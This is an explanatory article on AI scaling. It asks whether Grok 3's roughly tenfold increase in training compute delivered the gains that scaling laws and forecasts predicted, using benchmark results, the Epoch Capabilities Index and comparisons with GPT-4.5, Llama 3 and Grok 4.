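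The largest training runs have also grown more slowly than the projection assumed. Its central scenario had them growing 4.6-fold each year, which would have taken the record from Grok 3's 4.6×10^26 FLOP to about 2×10^27 by February 2026. But in mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. One reason is that developers found a way to improve their models with less compute. Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models could achieve the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

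GPT-6 Astra now appears to hold the record for training compute. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites October 2026 New York Times figures that put its training at nearly 10^27 calculations, about twice the estimate for Grok 4. Claude Mythos 5 may have used more, but the circulating figures for it are guesses.

Some people had credited xAI with a 10^27 FLOP run much earlier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* called that claim dubious. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach 10^27 FLOP, which supports that doubt. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that such a run would take at least 200,000 chips and that he didn't expect a new pretraining run of that size until 2027.

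Some of the most capable models have stayed below the 10^26 FLOP threshold that Grok 3 crossed. Anthropic's chief science officer said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than that, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) added that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and argued that this is bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large amounts of compute. A reply to that post noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. But Anthropic's statement covers models that advanced the frontier of capabilities, and a law that identifies dangerous models by compute alone would miss them.

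## Did Grok 3 perform as well as scaling predicted?

Without reasoning, Grok 3 improved on Grok 2 about as much as expected from ten times the compute. Its lead over the best rival models of early 2025 was much smaller and varied by subject. Outsiders can't test the scaling prediction directly, because it concerns a model's error in predicting text, and xAI hasn't published that figure for Grok 3.

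### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error, called its loss, falls as training grows. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). It is usually called the Chinchilla law, after the model they built to test it:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

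N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra error from too few parameters, and the third is the extra error from too little training. Those two terms together are the reducible loss.

Compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget must trade parameters (N) against tokens (D). At the best balance, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α+β), a result that *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also gives. The published exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so the combined exponent is about −0.154. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 30 percent (10^−0.154 ≈ 0.70), and fifteen times the compute cuts it by 34 percent.

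*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that the published constants of the Chinchilla scaling law fitted the original data poorly. With its corrected exponents, ten times the compute cuts reducible loss by about a third. The exponents that *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted to a different dataset give a similar result.

At Grok 3's scale, most of the loss is E, the part that scaling cannot reduce. With the original constants, going from 3×10^25 to 3×10^26 FLOP cuts the rest of the loss by 30 percent but lowers the total by only about 2 percent. This estimate is a long extrapolation, since Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to models with at most 16 billion parameters.

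The prediction also assumes that the developer uses the compute well. The DeepMind team projected that the best use of 1.27×10^26 FLOP would be to train a model with 1 trillion parameters on 21 trillion tokens. Extending that to 3×10^26 FLOP gives about 1.5 trillion parameters and 33 trillion tokens. This is only a rough guide to Grok 3, because the projection is for models that use every parameter for every token. If Grok 3 activates the same share of its parameters as Grok 2, it is close to that size. If it activates one in eight, it is far smaller, and xAI gave up some performance to make the model cheaper to run.

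### From loss to benchmark scores

A benchmark score is the share of test questions a model gets right, and no general formula converts loss into this share. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe scores with an S-shaped curve, so the same gain in ability adds many points to a model that gets half the questions right and few to one that gets almost none or almost all right. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) points out that the trend in scores also depends on the mix of questions.

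*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39 percent of cases. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that post-training can also shift scores with no change in pretraining compute.

Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that ten times the compute adds, on average, about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and about 17 points on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, though the MATH results are much more scattered. These averages probably overstate the effect of compute alone, because larger models also tend to be newer, and Denain notes that newer models beat older ones trained with the same compute.

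Ege Erdil of Epoch AI made more ambitious forecasts in early 2025, shortly after Grok 3 came out. Erdil expected the coming generation of models, at around 3×10^26 FLOP, to improve on existing ones by at least as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5. Erdil reasoned that if better methods halve the compute needed every five months, using ten times the compute is equivalent to about 17 months of such progress.

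Erdil's median forecasts for the best scores by the end of 2025 were 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and 75 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Both were too high. Anthropic reported about 81 percent on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI reported about 40 percent on FrontierMath for GPT-5.2. The forecasts covered the whole industry and included progress in reasoning, so they are a poor test of Grok 3's pretraining. The comparison with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is a better test.

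### How plain Grok 3 scored

Plain Grok 3 is a fairer test of pretraining than Grok 3 (Think) because it answers without reasoning at length. xAI reported all the scores below, in its Grok 3 launch post and, for Grok 2, in *Grok-2 Beta Release*.

| Benchmark | Grok 2 | Grok 3 | Best rival in xAI's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.0% | 75.4% | 65.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
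| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Not given | 52.2% | 39.2% (DeepSeek-V3) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Not given | 57.0% | 40.2% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 75.5% | 79.9% | 79.1% (Gemini 2.0) |
| MMMU (questions about images) | 66.1% | 73.2% | 72.7% (Gemini 2.0) |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | Not given | 43.6% | 44.3% (Gemini 2.0) |

Grok 3 led by 10 to 17 points in science, mathematics and programming, but it was almost level with Gemini 2.0 on the other three tests. The near tie on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, is the most surprising, because a larger model trained on more text should answer more factual questions correctly. Size did matter among xAI's own models, as the smaller Grok 3 mini scored only 21.7 percent on SimpleQA. Gemini 2.0 may have been trained with as much compute as Grok 3, in which case a tie between them is not evidence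 against scaling.

The large leads may not come from pretraining alone. xAI trained Grok 3 (Think) with reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics and coding problems, according to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, but hasn't said whether plain Grok 3 also benefited from that training.

Independent tests also show a large improvement over Grok 2. On Epoch AI's *Grok 3* page, the GPQA Diamond score rises from 54 to 68 percent and the MATH Level 5 score from 64 to 89 percent. Based on Denain's averages, 10 to 15 times the compute would add 12 to 14 points on GPQA Diamond and 17 to 20 on MATH Level 5. Grok 3 therefore met the trend on science and beat it on mathematics. However, GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so chance alone can move a score by several points.

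Epoch AI's figure of 68 percent is well below the 75.4 percent that xAI reported. Epoch AI lists the model under its April 2025 release to developers, so it may have tested a different version than xAI did. The two organizations may also have prompted the model differently.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure that combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number. It is scaled so that the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). The values below are from Epoch AI's December 2025 table.

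| Model | Kind | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Plain | 118.6 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Plain | 125.8 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | Plain | 129.8 |
| Grok 2 | Plain | 130.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Plain | 134.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Plain | 135.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | Plain | 137.2 |
| Grok 3 | Plain | 138.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | Reasoning | 140.7 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 142.3 |
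| Grok 4 | Reasoning | 147.4 |

Erdil's forecast held for xAI's own models, since Grok 3 is 8.4 points above Grok 2 and GPT-4 is 7.2 points above GPT-3.5. It failed in comparison with other companies' models, because Grok 3 was only 3.4 points above Gemini 2.0 Pro. These differences are uncertain, as Epoch AI's interval for Grok 3 runs from 134.5 to 140.6 and its interval for Grok 2 is wider.

Grok 3 also took first place in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. An early version scored 1402, give or take about 7 points, after 7,829 votes, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Grok-3 (codename “chocolate”) is now #1 in Chatbot Arena* (2025). It was the first model to score above 1400. The second-place model scored 1385. A 17-point lead means voters would prefer Grok 3 to that model only about 52 percent of the time.

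The ranking is weak evidence about pretraining for other reasons too. Nathan Lambert noted in Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* that the Arena favours models that rarely refuse requests, and that Gemini 2.0 Pro had led every category weeks before. Grok 3's lead was also short. Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* reported that GPT-4.5 took first place in most categories the week after its launch in late February.

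### Grok 3 (Think) and the disputed chart

xAI's headline result for Grok 3 (Think) was 93.3 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition that had taken place only days before the launch. The questions were too new to have been in the pretraining data. But xAI obtained the score at cons@64, which means sampling 64 answers to each problem and submitting the most common one. This can raise a score a lot. If a model finds the right answer in 40 percent of its attempts and its wrong answers are all different, the right answer will almost always win the vote.

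Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* reports that an OpenAI employee objected on X that xAI was comparing these scores with a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. With one attempt per problem, o3-mini-high scored 86.6 percent, ahead of the smaller Grok 3 mini (Think) at 82 percent and Grok 3 (Think) at 77.3 percent. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, replied that xAI was following OpenAI's own practice. Even if that is true, it doesn't make the comparison fair.

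The objection doesn't apply to all of xAI's results. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini (Think) beat o3-mini-high on AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench without the additional computation.

The small model also matched or beat the larger one on some tests. It had a higher single-attempt score on AIME 2025 and scored 80.4 percent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 79.4 for the larger model. For this kind of problem, a larger pretrained model evidently had little advantage at that stage. Both models were still in training, and xAI may have been able to train the small one more because it is cheaper to run. Erdil noted that Grok 3 was only somewhat better than DeepSeek-R1 at competition mathematics, and inferred that xAI had not yet put substantial resources into reinforcement learning.

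### Did the extra compute pay off?

Many commentators took Grok 3 as proof that scaling still worked. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Grok 3* called it perhaps the clearest victory yet for the view that more compute beats cleverer methods. The business professor Ethan Mollick thought it continued the pretraining scaling law, according to *Go Grok Yourself*, Zvi Mowshowitz's collection of reactions to the model. Lambert thought scale was the simplest explanation, but that most of the gain could have come from other techniques. xAI changed the model, the data and the training methods along with the compute, and it hasn't published enough to separate their effects.

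*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* suggests that Meta's Llama 3 models allow a cleaner comparison, because Meta released them within eight months and changed its methods little in that time. On Epoch AI's index, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scores 12.3 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter version. Meta trained both on about 15 trillion tokens, so the larger model used roughly 50 times the compute, and the gain was about 7 points per tenfold increase. Grok 3 gained 7.1 to 8.4 points over Grok 2 per tenfold increase, depending on whether it used 15 or 10 times the compute. The similar rates support the view that scale explains most of Grok 3's improvement, though the Llama gains were much smaller at the top of the range, where the 405-billion-parameter model scores only 2.7 points higher than the 70-billion-parameter one with about six times the compute.

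Sceptics compared Grok 3 with its rivals instead, and saw roughly equal performance from ten times the compute. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose reaction Mowshowitz also included, saw no major leap forward. DeepSeek-V3 is the strongest example for the sceptics' view. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which implies about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, or roughly one percent of Grok 3's compute. The model's March 2025 version scores only 2.2 points below Grok 3 on Epoch AI's index.

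One reply is that "tenfold" exaggerates the difference in compute, because rivals had moved past GPT-4. Some analysts put the real increase at 3 to 5 times. Erdil estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used about twice GPT-4's compute, and Epoch AI later wrote that most of the best models since GPT-4 had used less than three times as much. If Grok 3 took 3×10^26 FLOP to train, it used 5 to 7 times as much compute as a model trained with two to three times GPT-4's compute. By Denain's average, that increase would add 8 to 10 points on GPQA Diamond, close to the 10.4-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet in xAI's table. Grok 3's smaller leads on other tests still need another explanation.

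Erdil's explanation was that xAI's methods were less efficient than those of OpenAI, Anthropic and possibly DeepSeek. On that view, scaling is fairly measured by comparing models from the same company, and OpenAI's next large model should improve on GPT-4o about as much as Grok 3 improved on Grok 2. Erdil added that this estimate was probably slightly too high, because xAI had also been catching up on methods.

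### The comparison with GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is the best available check on Erdil's argument, because OpenAI also built it by scaling up pretraining and released it without a reasoning stage. It scores 7.3 points higher than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index, close to the 8.4-point gain from Grok 2 to Grok 3. Because two companies got similar gains from scaling up, Grok 3's gain is less likely to have been specific to xAI.

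The result gives less support to the idea that xAI was far behind in efficiency. Grok 2 and GPT-4o were about level on the index, and so were their successors, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-4.5 scored 69 percent on GPQA Diamond, against 68 for Grok 3, and 79 percent on MATH Level 5, against 89. But OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used for either of its models, and if GPT-4.5 used much less than Grok 3, OpenAI's methods were still better.

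Many people were nevertheless disappointed by GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI seemed to consider it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. The disappointment was partly due to timing, because OpenAI had released many improved models since GPT-4 and users saw the gain in small steps. Reasoning models had also raised expectations. OpenAI's o1, released two months before GPT-4.5, scores 5 points higher on the index.

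### What Grok 4 added

For Grok 4, released in July 2025, xAI put more compute into reinforcement learning instead of pretraining. Grok 4 apparently has the same base model as Grok 3, and some analysts think its reinforcement learning used about as much compute as its pretraining. It scores 8.7 points above plain Grok 3 on the index, a slightly larger gain than from Grok 2 to Grok 3. If the analysts are right, doubling the total compute this way raised the score about as much as the earlier tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

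That comparison overstates the benefit of the later spending, because Grok 3 (Think) already had some of it. On GPQA Diamond, xAI reported 84.6 percent for Grok 3 (Think) with extra computation at answer time, and Epoch AI measured 87 percent for Grok 4. The first, smaller round of reinforcement learning may therefore have produced most of the gain on that test, although scores this high leave little room for improvement.

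Grok 4 did not put xAI clearly ahead either. It scores less than a point above OpenAI's o3 on the index, though o3 came out three months earlier, and GPT-5 passed Grok 4 a month later. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". The same criticism applied to Grok 3, and by the time of Grok 4, xAI had tried brute force with two kinds of training.

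### Pretraining after Grok 3

Developers responded to these results by putting more effort into reinforcement learning. Before reasoning models, they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for later training, according to Epoch AI. Tripling the compute for later training therefore added little to the total, and with the new techniques it improved models at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. OpenAI did this with GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

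A shortage of chips also held pretraining back. You estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025, when the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments.

Epoch AI expected the shift to be temporary, because reinforcement learning stops being a low-compute alternative once it uses nearly as much compute as pretraining. In September 2025 it predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The reported figure for GPT-6 Astra, nearly 10^27 FLOP, fits that prediction, but OpenAI hasn't said how much of the total went into pretraining.
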